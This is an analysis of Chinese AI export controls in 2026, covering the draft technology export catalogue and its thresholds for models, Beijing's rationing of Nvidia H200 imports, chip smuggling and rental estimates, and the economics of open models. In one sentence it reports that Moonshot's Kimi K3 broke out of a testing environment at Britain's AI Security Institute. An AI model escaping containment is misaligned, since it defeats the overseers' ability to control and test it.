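A research institute at Fudan University criticised this route as "bath-style" expansion, in which a company uses a Singapore shell company to wash off its Chinese origins and an American buyer then takes over what engineers in China built.

American policy is partly to blame for Chinese AI companies moving abroad, according to *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times. In August 2023 the United States began restricting American investment in Chinese AI, and some American funds responded by requiring the Chinese companies they had backed to leave China. The commentary cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. The complaint has some force, but the commentary doesn't mention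 that blocking sales also gives founders a good reason to set up abroad before writing any code, if they expect Beijing to veto a foreign buyer.

In early June 2026 the government tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data, and the new rules took effect on 1 July. Officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control law, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. The newspaper has also reported that China extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private firms.

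All these measures act on people, shares and deals. In the Manus case, officials stepped in only after the staff had left and the buyer had announced its price. Rong sees the export catalogue as the missing part, because it lists the technologies the state regards as national assets, so companies know in advance which ones they are.

### Fear of Mythos, and of China's own models

Since about June, the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, had been leading meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on restricting foreign access to the country's best AI models. NDRC officials also attended. Two of Reuters' sources said the talks covered both closed and open models, and that any limits might apply only to future ones. One said officials had also discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Laboratory leaders told Graylin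 in Shanghai that same month that the government had not pressed them to close their weights. Both accounts may be true, since the ministry was still asking for views.

Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, and feared that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, has said publicly that China needs a Mythos of its own. His company sells security products to the government and would benefit from the alarm, but the worry is reasonable. If a Chinese laboratory built such a model and published its weights as usual, foreign intelligence services and criminals could modify it and use it against Chinese networks.

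MOFCOM makes a similar argument in public. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that a ministry spokesperson warned that AI able to write and alter malicious code could help attackers reach critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, and that non-state groups might get hold of it. There is already some evidence of misuse. In a November 2026 report for Bloomberg, Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also broke out of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not then attack other companies' websites.

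This is a good reason to control hacking tools and perhaps the weights of very capable models. It is a much weaker explanation for the same draft's entries on machine translation and solar wafers, though the ministry cites uses for the wafers in space and defence.

### Following the American example

MOFCOM says the draft revision is routine and directed at no particular country, according to Xie and Huang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). The full Q&A, in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (IT之家, 2026), adds that every major economy controls such exports to some degree and that China has looked to international practice. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences makes the same case in Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), calling export controls a sovereign right that some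 countries abuse.

Foreign observers doubt that the new draft is routine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to the same catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business. The addition gave China a say in any sale. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told the newspaper that the new draft was "more than routine maintenance" because it covers industries in which China has a growing edge.

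The push in Beijing for controls began before the June shutdown of Claude Fable 5, so it does not look like simple retaliation. The Manus order came two months before the shutdown. In May, Chinese legal experts at the Supreme People's Court roundtable proposed a graded system, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release, or on use outside China, for the most sensitive frontier models. The shutdown probably helped the people in Beijing who wanted controls, since Washington had just shown that a government could restrict a finished model. It also made such a step easier to defend abroad, despite Xi's appeal in July against overusing national security arguments.

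### The draft catalogue of 16 October 2026

Chinese law lets companies export most technology freely if they register the contract. Exceptions are listed in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which MOFCOM has revised with the Ministry of Science and Technology since 2001. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. The previous revision, in July 2025, added methods of making lithium-ion batteries. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET at Georgetown University, interprets this as a sign of confidence that China led the world in these methods.

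MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) proposes 40 additions to China's technology export catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are licence requirements, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the entries in English. The bans cover AI that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents for those settings, certain systems for authenticating media, and large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service.

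A model trained on "important data", the second most sensitive class in Chinese data law after "core data", would need an export licence. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that this entry does not cover a model if the data was legally public, or if the data made up no more than 0.1% of the training material and the model meets further conditions, such as not reproducing the data in its answers. A company could therefore need a licence to export a model even though none of the original data leaves China.

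For models in general, the draft sets three tests, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- The developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train the model.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The licence requirement then applies to the model's core technologies, including its weights, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient.

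The list would also require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, some designs for AI and memory chips, and the technology that connects more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster. It also includes voice recognition and translation between Chinese and minority languages. Agents are covered if, for example, they can split a job into a chain of at least 20 steps with a required accuracy, or choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools. Because agents improve so quickly, the entries on agents may eventually affect more companies than those on very large models.

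Under the draft, foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without a licence. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export. China's ministry considers whether the technology itself moves from China to another country, and a model that serves foreign customers from a server in Hangzhou does not. The ministry gave this assurance only for restricted models, so it may not extend to a model trained on core data.

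MOFCOM also promises "automatic" licences, which companies would get more or less on filing, for activities including releasing AI technology as open source, running Chinese-owned data centres abroad, having chips made at foreign factories and doing joint research with foreign resources. Members of WAICO would get extra help with exports for training, shared technology and rule-making. That gives membership a practical benefit beyond the models anyone can download.

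One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party become its owner or actual controller. The last of these closely fits Manus. Companies must state the recipient, destination country, purpose and approximate price, and must also register exports that were already under way. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether the list covers their technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier revision that came with an interim registration system, and suggests that Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license.

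The comment period closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final version by 5 December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted by the Korean law firm on 1 December, describes the final scope as still to be settled after the consultation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, still describes a proposal. Both firms may have written their notes before the comment period ended, but final rules would have been widely reported.

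### DeepSeek-V4-Pro under the three tests

DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how the draft would work in practice.

Outsiders have to estimate training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Only active parameters count because models of this type use only some of their parameters for each token. For its earlier V3 model, DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. V4-Pro is larger, but even if DeepSeek had tripled both numbers, the total would be only about 3 × 10^25, so V4-Pro is probably below the threshold too.

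V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it also falls short of the size test. But Rong places it in the world's top ten, and a model has to meet only one test, so the draft would cover it.

DeepSeek has already published V4-Pro's complete weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. The draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so Rong concludes that the new rules would not restrict V4-Pro in substance. A company in Delhi could keep using the model, or download it for the first time, without Beijing's approval. Unpublished training code or checkpoints would presumably remain subject to control, since the exemption covers only public technology.

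Kimi K3 would also be exempt, for a different reason. Although it has more than two trillion parameters, Moonshot has published the weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over two trillion, but it gets no exemption because Baidu has kept it closed.

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a successor with the same figures but not released it. The exemption does not apply, and what DeepSeek may do depends on how it would send the model abroad.

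| What DeepSeek wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sell access through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Put a lightweight version on phones or laptops | No licence |
| Run the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Publish the weights as open source | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Hand the unpublished weights to a foreign cloud company | Ordinary licence |
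| Sell the technology to a foreign buyer | Ordinary licence; registration required already |

The fourth row matters most for everyone outside China. A model becomes exempt once it is public, but publishing it would itself need a licence. The state would therefore know about each major release in advance, even if it approved them all.

Officials apply the ranking test on the date of export, so a model that has dropped out of the top ten no longer meets it. The size test is fixed, but models are growing. Alibaba announced in September that it plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, so a threshold that covers a handful of Chinese models today could soon cover most new flagships. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue as they fall behind, but it has not said how often.

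### What the laboratories have changed

Some Chinese developers have already become more careful about what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so customers cannot download the full version. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong that the cyber abilities of models would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

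Developers that publish their weights cannot screen requests as Anthropic does with Fable 5, so they have to build any protection into the model itself. One method is to remove material about offensive hacking from the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called this "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but said no method could remove the risk completely. A skilled user can later train an open model on the missing material.

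The October draft only partly explains these changes. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared. It had attended the ministry's meetings by then, but it also had customers abroad who would not welcome a hacking scandal. Alibaba had withheld some models before, and as a cloud provider it can earn more from a model nobody else can host. Still, Alibaba also attended the summer meetings, and keeping its flagship closed means it does not have to test whether an "automatic" licence would be granted automatically.

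### The end of open release, or a reserve power

On a pessimistic reading, the draft begins to close off Chinese open models. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute expects the paperwork to delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese companies and global cloud providers, according to comments to the South China Morning Post reported in Shivam (2026), *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Those partnerships matter to companies short of chips, such as Moonshot, and Z.ai sells through Amazon Web Services. Colville also said it was unclear what the ministry's promise of immediate clearance would mean in practice.

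The interim rules add to that uncertainty. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list licensing a model's weights to a foreign user among the activities that companies must now register. An open-source licence grants that permission to everyone, including foreigners, so a cautious lawyer might tell a laboratory to register before publishing a listed model. The ministry's answers about automatic licences do not settle this, because they concern the final catalogue. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register.

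The text of the draft gives more support to Thorbecke, who reads it as a power to be held in reserve. It exempts everything already public and promises to speed up the rest. Officials who wanted to end open release could have put the weights of top models among the six bans, or left open source out of the list of automatic licences. The catalogue also contains none of the tougher ideas from the July discussions, such as making leaks of AI technology a national security offence.

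A reserve power can change behaviour without being used. A laboratory that has to file for every big release has a reason to tone the model down first, or to keep it closed and sell it through an API, which needs no filing. If most companies chose the second option, China's best models could gradually become closed even if the ministry never refused a licence.

Evidence of which reading is right will come from the next Chinese model that meets one of the three tests and whose developer wants to publish it after the catalogue takes effect. Downloads of older models will not show this, because those models are exempt. If the weights appear within days of the filing, automatic licences work as the ministry says. A long silence from a company that has always published would be harder to interpret, because outsiders would not know whether officials had objected or the company had itself chosen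 not to publish.

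## Do chip sales make China dependent or more capable?

While Chinese officials drafted controls on AI technology exports, they were also limiting imports of American chips. Since August 2025 they have restricted first Nvidia's H20 and then its more powerful H200, after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell both to China. Americans had argued mostly about what China would do with the chips, but for long stretches China did not accept them.

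If Lutnick and Huang were right, Chinese companies would buy American chips whenever they could, Huawei would lose customers and Washington would gain leverage. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials in Washington also seem to have hoped that H200 sales would slow China's push for chip independence. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) forecast that the chips would mainly make China more capable. McGuire also thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips.

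### The H20, which Beijing turned away

Chinese companies bought Nvidia's H20 chip freely until April 2025, importing almost $18 billion worth, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The Trump administration then blocked the chip. That summer, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded the president to allow it again in return for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia told investors it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth in a single quarter, although the US government had not published any regulation on the 15% share (Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025)).

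By then Chinese officials had told companies to stop buying, citing security risks. Nvidia had promised its Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, and The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* described thousands of finished chips lying unused at an American packaging company. In October 2025 customs officers stepped up inspections to make sure Chinese AI companies were not still ordering the chip (Trivium China's *Beijing stops foreign chips at the border*, 2025). In November Huang conceded that large orders had "never materialised", and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China (Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*).

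Chinese companies clearly depended on Nvidia, but this gave Washington no leverage over the Chinese officials who could overrule them. The timing also hurt Lutnick's plan to get Chinese developers "addicted". Washington had cut off H20 sales three months before he described it, so Chinese officials had just seen how the United States could use that dependence.

### The H200, licensed but mostly not delivered

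In December 2025, Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Washington collects its 25% share of these sales as a tariff, because every chip must pass through the United States for inspection on its way from Taiwan to China.

Nvidia told Chinese clients that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips by mid-February. Chinese officials held emergency meetings and considered requiring each buyer to also buy a set proportion of domestic chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

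The United States licensed chip exports much faster than China let the chips in. Licensing records are normally confidential, but in November 2026 Brian Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, used his legal authority to publish them. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868. Nvidia could sell 75,000 H200s to Alibaba and similar numbers to ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell comparable quantities of its own chip to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The ride-hailing company Didi got permission to buy almost 100,000 chips from the two suppliers. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette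 Kress, said the company had earned nothing from the H200 in China and that she did not know whether Beijing would let any in.

Small deliveries began in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Each could buy up to 100,000, but officials wanted most of the chips kept in Hong Kong, where neither company had a data centre. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

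This trade was a small part of Nvidia's revenue. H200 shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that Croucher cites, the last one reported before mid-November. The following quarter's $2.4 billion, which may include other chips of the H200's generation, was about 2% of total revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November Kress announced, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped these shipments.

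The Hong Kong stockpile is hard to reconcile with those accounts. Even at a low guess of $20,000 a chip, 600,000 H200s would be worth $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or Reuters' sources put the number too high.

### Why Beijing rations chips its companies want

Chinese technology companies still want Nvidia's hardware badly. In October 2026 The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards. These workstation cards are weaker than the H200 but legal to export. Nvidia could not guarantee the orders, and one source said buyers might get 5% to 10% of what they ordered. On the unofficial market, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000)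 by the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

The planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry fear that large imports of American processors would hold back the Chinese chip industry, and they also cite cybersecurity risks (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). They relax their limits when computing power is short. In July, as laboratories struggled to find enough, officials offered to approve some H200 purchases, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. In September they signalled that they might allow the RTX PRO 5500, according to The Information's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*.

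The Korean journalist 서 described the conditions of the July offer in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*. Companies could use the H200 only to train models, and only on public data. For inference, or running finished models, they were to use Chinese chips first. This division suits Huawei. Nvidia's hardware and software are furthest ahead at tightly linking the thousands of chips needed to train a large model. Weaker chips handle inference better than training, and demand for inference grows with every new user, so officials reserved a large market for domestic suppliers.

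Lutnick's forecast therefore held for Chinese companies but not for China as a whole. His plan depends on China buying enough American chips that losing them would hurt, and Beijing decides how many it buys. When Nvidia stopped shipping in November, Chinese laboratories lost a supply that their own government had already limited.

Beijing's caution also suggests that its officials take Lutnick's reasoning seriously. If they thought American chips would do nothing to slow Huawei, they would have little reason to leave hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong during a shortage. Officials have relaxed the limits when supplies ran short, which gives some support to the sellers' hope that steady American supply would weaken Beijing's resistance. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a longer pattern, in which Beijing restricts foreign companies'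 access to a market as Chinese companies become able to serve it. If that pattern holds, Nvidia's access would shrink as Huawei improved.

### How much the licensed chips would have added

The licences show how much computing power China gave up. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's maximum speed at a standard kind of arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The H200 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 but calculates at about the same speed, and Reuters describes AMD's MI325X as the H200's equivalent (The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)). The licensed chips therefore come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents.

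Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, which happens to match the total for the licensed chips. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, which puts the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The licensed chips would have equalled about 80% of that, or nearly ten months of Chinese production.

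Both inputs are uncertain. Chan (2026) cites market data giving Huawei only about half of domestic AI chip sales in 2025. At that share, Chinese output would be 1.76 million H100-equivalents, and the licensed chips would equal six months of it. Epoch also warns that Huawei's chips probably perform below their specifications because its software is less mature. If they deliver three-quarters of their specified performance, effective Chinese output falls to about 825,000, and the licensed chips would equal slightly more than a year of it.

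The table uses the middle estimate of 1.1 million a year and treats all the chips that companies applied to export as equal to the H200.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Months of Chinese output at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| H20s imported before the April 2025 ban | 220,000 | 2 |
| H200s reported in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 7 |
| Chips smuggled through 2025, middle estimate | 660,000 | 7 |
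| Chips licensed by May 2026 | 880,000 | 10 |
| Chips companies applied to export by May 2026 | 3,400,000 | 37 |

The three million H200s in McGuire's warning would equal almost three years of Chinese production at this rate, so his arithmetic is sound, but the deliveries he assumed never came. If five companies received 10,000 chips each, the total would equal little more than two weeks of domestic output.

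### Smuggled chips

Smuggling probably brought China about three times as much computing power as its legal H20 imports did. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Its 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

They estimated it in two ways. First, they collected allegations from indictments and newspaper investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted these for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled them up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the volume each probably handled, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave 700,000. The final figure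 combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first.

The detection rate matters most and is the hardest to know. Epoch based its estimate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case describe $2.5 billion of diverted servers but explicitly place only $510 million in China. Megaspeed's share is the gap between the chips it imported and the chips Nvidia counted at its sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

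Other researchers have published similar figures. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated about 100,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 alone, compared with Epoch's 159,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 through 2025. The similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the ChinaTalk estimate starts from the think tank's number and Epoch took much of its dealer model from the think tank.

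Nvidia has not provided a better count. Senators asked Huang in December 2026 how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire called his answers evasive. Smuggling seems to have become harder in 2026. Prices on the unofficial market have tripled, although rising demand would also push them up. 서 reports that industry observers attributed Beijing's July offer on the H200 partly to an American crackdown on smuggling through Southeast Asia. If they are right, enforcement did more to open the Chinese market to legal sales than the licences had.

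### Rented chips

Epoch's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres. This may be the largest channel, and it has the weakest data. A Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times describes China's choice over the H200 as a decision to support domestic chipmakers and remotely use computing power in other countries.

The best indication of the scale is indirect. After BIS issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). Epoch puts the price of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, at roughly $40,000, so the forecast loss equals the revenue from 1.1 million to 1.6 million B300s.

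That range overstates how much Chinese customers rent, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes networking equipment and the rule requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries regardless of who uses the chips. But on paper a B300 is almost seven times as powerful as Huawei's latest Ascend. Even if only a fifth of the lost sales would have served Chinese customers, one year of new rented capacity would come close to Huawei's output for 2026.

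Chip rentals also turned out to give Washington the leverage that Lutnick wanted. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease B300s after the rule appeared, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. MOFCOM promised unspecified "countermeasures". Chinese officials had avoided depending on imported chips, even though Washington could not have taken those back. Their companies came to depend on rented chips, and Washington could cut off that access within months.

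Kress said the rule would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Her statement supports the hawks' argument that Chinese orders add little to research budgets while chips are scarce.

### Have the controls helped Huawei?

American bans on selling chips to China send customers to Huawei, while American bans on advanced memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can make for them.

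In the first quarter of 2026, Chinese demand for domestic AI computing power rose 417% from a year earlier while supply rose 128%, according to Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China's AI Chip Boom* (2026), which cites a state-backed research academy. Any Chinese company that can get factory capacity can sell its chips. Domestic suppliers had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to data Chan cites, whereas Nvidia had 90% or more before 2023. In August, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of the high-end market this year. Some of this gain reflects Nvidia's absence, since a supplier's share rises when its rival is barred from selling, even if it makes no more chips.

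Epoch estimates, though, that Huawei's chip production will rise from 800,000 in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. Much of the growth depends on foreign parts that Huawei bought before the controls took effect or obtained by getting around them. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and China has only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch expects about 240,000 of this year's chips to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, another 750,000 to use a slower kind, and the rest to rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The stockpile should run out this year.

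Huawei's manufacturers also lack the most advanced lithography machines, so they have to print each layer in several passes on older ones. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of those that work. Huawei's newest Ascend chip has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100 from 2022. Epoch concludes that the controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete, and doubts that Huawei will catch up by 2030.

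Chan agrees about the near term but thinks the controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the longer run. Those two views are compatible. It is harder to say how Huawei would have done without any controls. It could have used TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips and bought Korean memory, so its products would probably have been better. But it would also have had to win customers from Nvidia, and Chinese companies would have had less reason to put up with its software.

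The warning that restricting chip sales helps Huawei has the most support in software. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA tools, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. But a shortage of Nvidia chips forces Chinese labs to work with CANN, and the problems they report help Huawei improve it. Huawei has also released much of CANN as open source and built its latest chip to support CUDA's style of programming.

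Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, Chinese software has improved a good deal since DeepSeek's failure, but the large orders for Nvidia's workstation cards suggest that most companies would still rather not rely on it.

Selling the H200 in volume would probably not have reduced Huawei's output in 2026, because Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. It would have shortened the queue for Huawei's chips and lowered their prices, leaving the company with less money to expand and fewer programmers who have to learn its tools. Those losses would matter more towards 2028, when Epoch expects Chinese memory supply to have grown substantially. The argument that sales hold Huawei back therefore gets stronger as Chinese factories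 improve, while the case for denying chips is strongest now, when each imported chip adds most to China's own supply.

### What the forecasts got right

McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. His main scenario was 400,000 in 2025, and his aggressive case was 800,000, twice the company's reported targets. Epoch now thinks the aggressive figure was right for that year. His conclusion still held, because he calculated that even in the aggressive case Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch's estimate is just under that.

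His explanation of Beijing's motives held up less well. If officials had refused the H20 only to get something better, they should have accepted the H200, but they rationed it for most of a year. He could reply that they were holding out for Blackwell chips, which Nvidia had asked to sell and Trump had not approved, but that would hardly explain why they reserved inference for domestic chips.

Huang was right that Nvidia would lose the Chinese market, and by October he estimated its share of AI data-centre chips there at effectively zero. His claim in April that China already had plenty of chips looks wrong, given the tripled prices and the huge orders for workstation cards. The forecast that sales would give Washington leverage has hardly been tested, because Beijing never let its companies come to rely on licensed chips.

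Better data could settle several remaining disputes. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to determine exactly how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia. That would replace Epoch's assumed detection rate with a count, at least for the main smuggling route. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* proposes requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Licence applications under the November rule could provide some of the same information sooner.

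Whether the controls have helped Huawei should become clearer in 2027. If its output keeps rising after its stockpile of foreign memory runs out, Chinese suppliers will have replaced a part that Washington tried to keep from China. If output falls, much of the growth since 2024 came from the stockpile. Testing whether Chinese laboratories depend on Nvidia's software would require letting them choose freely between Nvidia and Huawei, which neither government will currently allow.

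## What a country that is behind can restrict

When a government stops its companies from selling a product abroad, foreign buyers lose the difference between that product and the best substitute they can still get. American controls on Nvidia's chips hurt Chinese laboratories because no other supplier comes close, whereas if China withheld its AI models, most customers could turn to better American ones. On this argument, China publishes its models because a country that is behind gains little from restriction, while the leader does benefit from it. Some people go further and conclude that China cannot yet run restrictive export regimes at all.

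Ding and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* that a government should treat a technology as strategic, instead of leaving it to the market, when the technology has important effects that private firms ignore and that rival countries compete over. These effects can come from barriers to entry that keep an early leader ahead, from uses across the whole economy, or from reliance on a foreign supplier with few competitors.

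Wright (2021), in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)*, summarises the theory as the product of importance, externality and nationalization. The externality is the benefit that reaches people other than the buyer and seller, and nationalization is how much of that benefit stays inside one country. Because the factors multiply, a very important technology can still score close to zero if other countries share its benefits. Open-weight models are close to this case, since a company in Delhi downloads the same file as one in Hangzhou, while Nvidia's best chips are near the other extreme.

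In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged that more openness was mostly good for society in the short term and harder to assess after that. A central worry is that openness could make the race between developers closer, and they may then accept more danger to get ahead. A leader that shares its work gives up the lead that would let it slow down, but a follower has much less to lose by sharing. Bostrom also notes that firms do open research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill to keep up with what others discover. That motive suits a company that is catching up.

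American companies have often behaved as this argument predicts. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, and kept its weights private. Meta published the weights of its Llama models while it trailed, then kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, when that model came within three points of the best model in Epoch AI's data. Governments are less predictable. The United States leads but still wants to export its whole AI stack, because selling to friendly countries also brings influence. A country's position determines how much it could gain by withholding its technology, but its government may have other aims.

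### What a buyer would lose

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware.

If Washington barred a bank in Jakarta from every American model, the bank's best option would fall from 65 points to about 47. If Washington barred it only from Anthropic's models, the bank could switch to OpenAI or Google, whose best models score somewhere in between. If Beijing instead barred the bank from Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could buy Fable 5.2, a better model.

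The bank would also pay more. Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine, lists K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges five times as much for both with Fable 5.1. But the bank could choose a cheaper American model. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reported in October that GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the index's ten highest scorers, cost $0.96 per task, compared with $13.04 for Fable 5.1.

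A bank that has to run the model on its own machines has fewer alternatives. In late October the highest score among models with published weights was 32, reached by one model from DeepSeek and one from Z.ai. K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised for early November, scored 46. Without Chinese open models, the bank might have to use a model that scores about 15 points lower, unless one of the newer Western releases turns out to be much stronger. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, both score 20, so a ban on Qwen would hardly affect users of small models.

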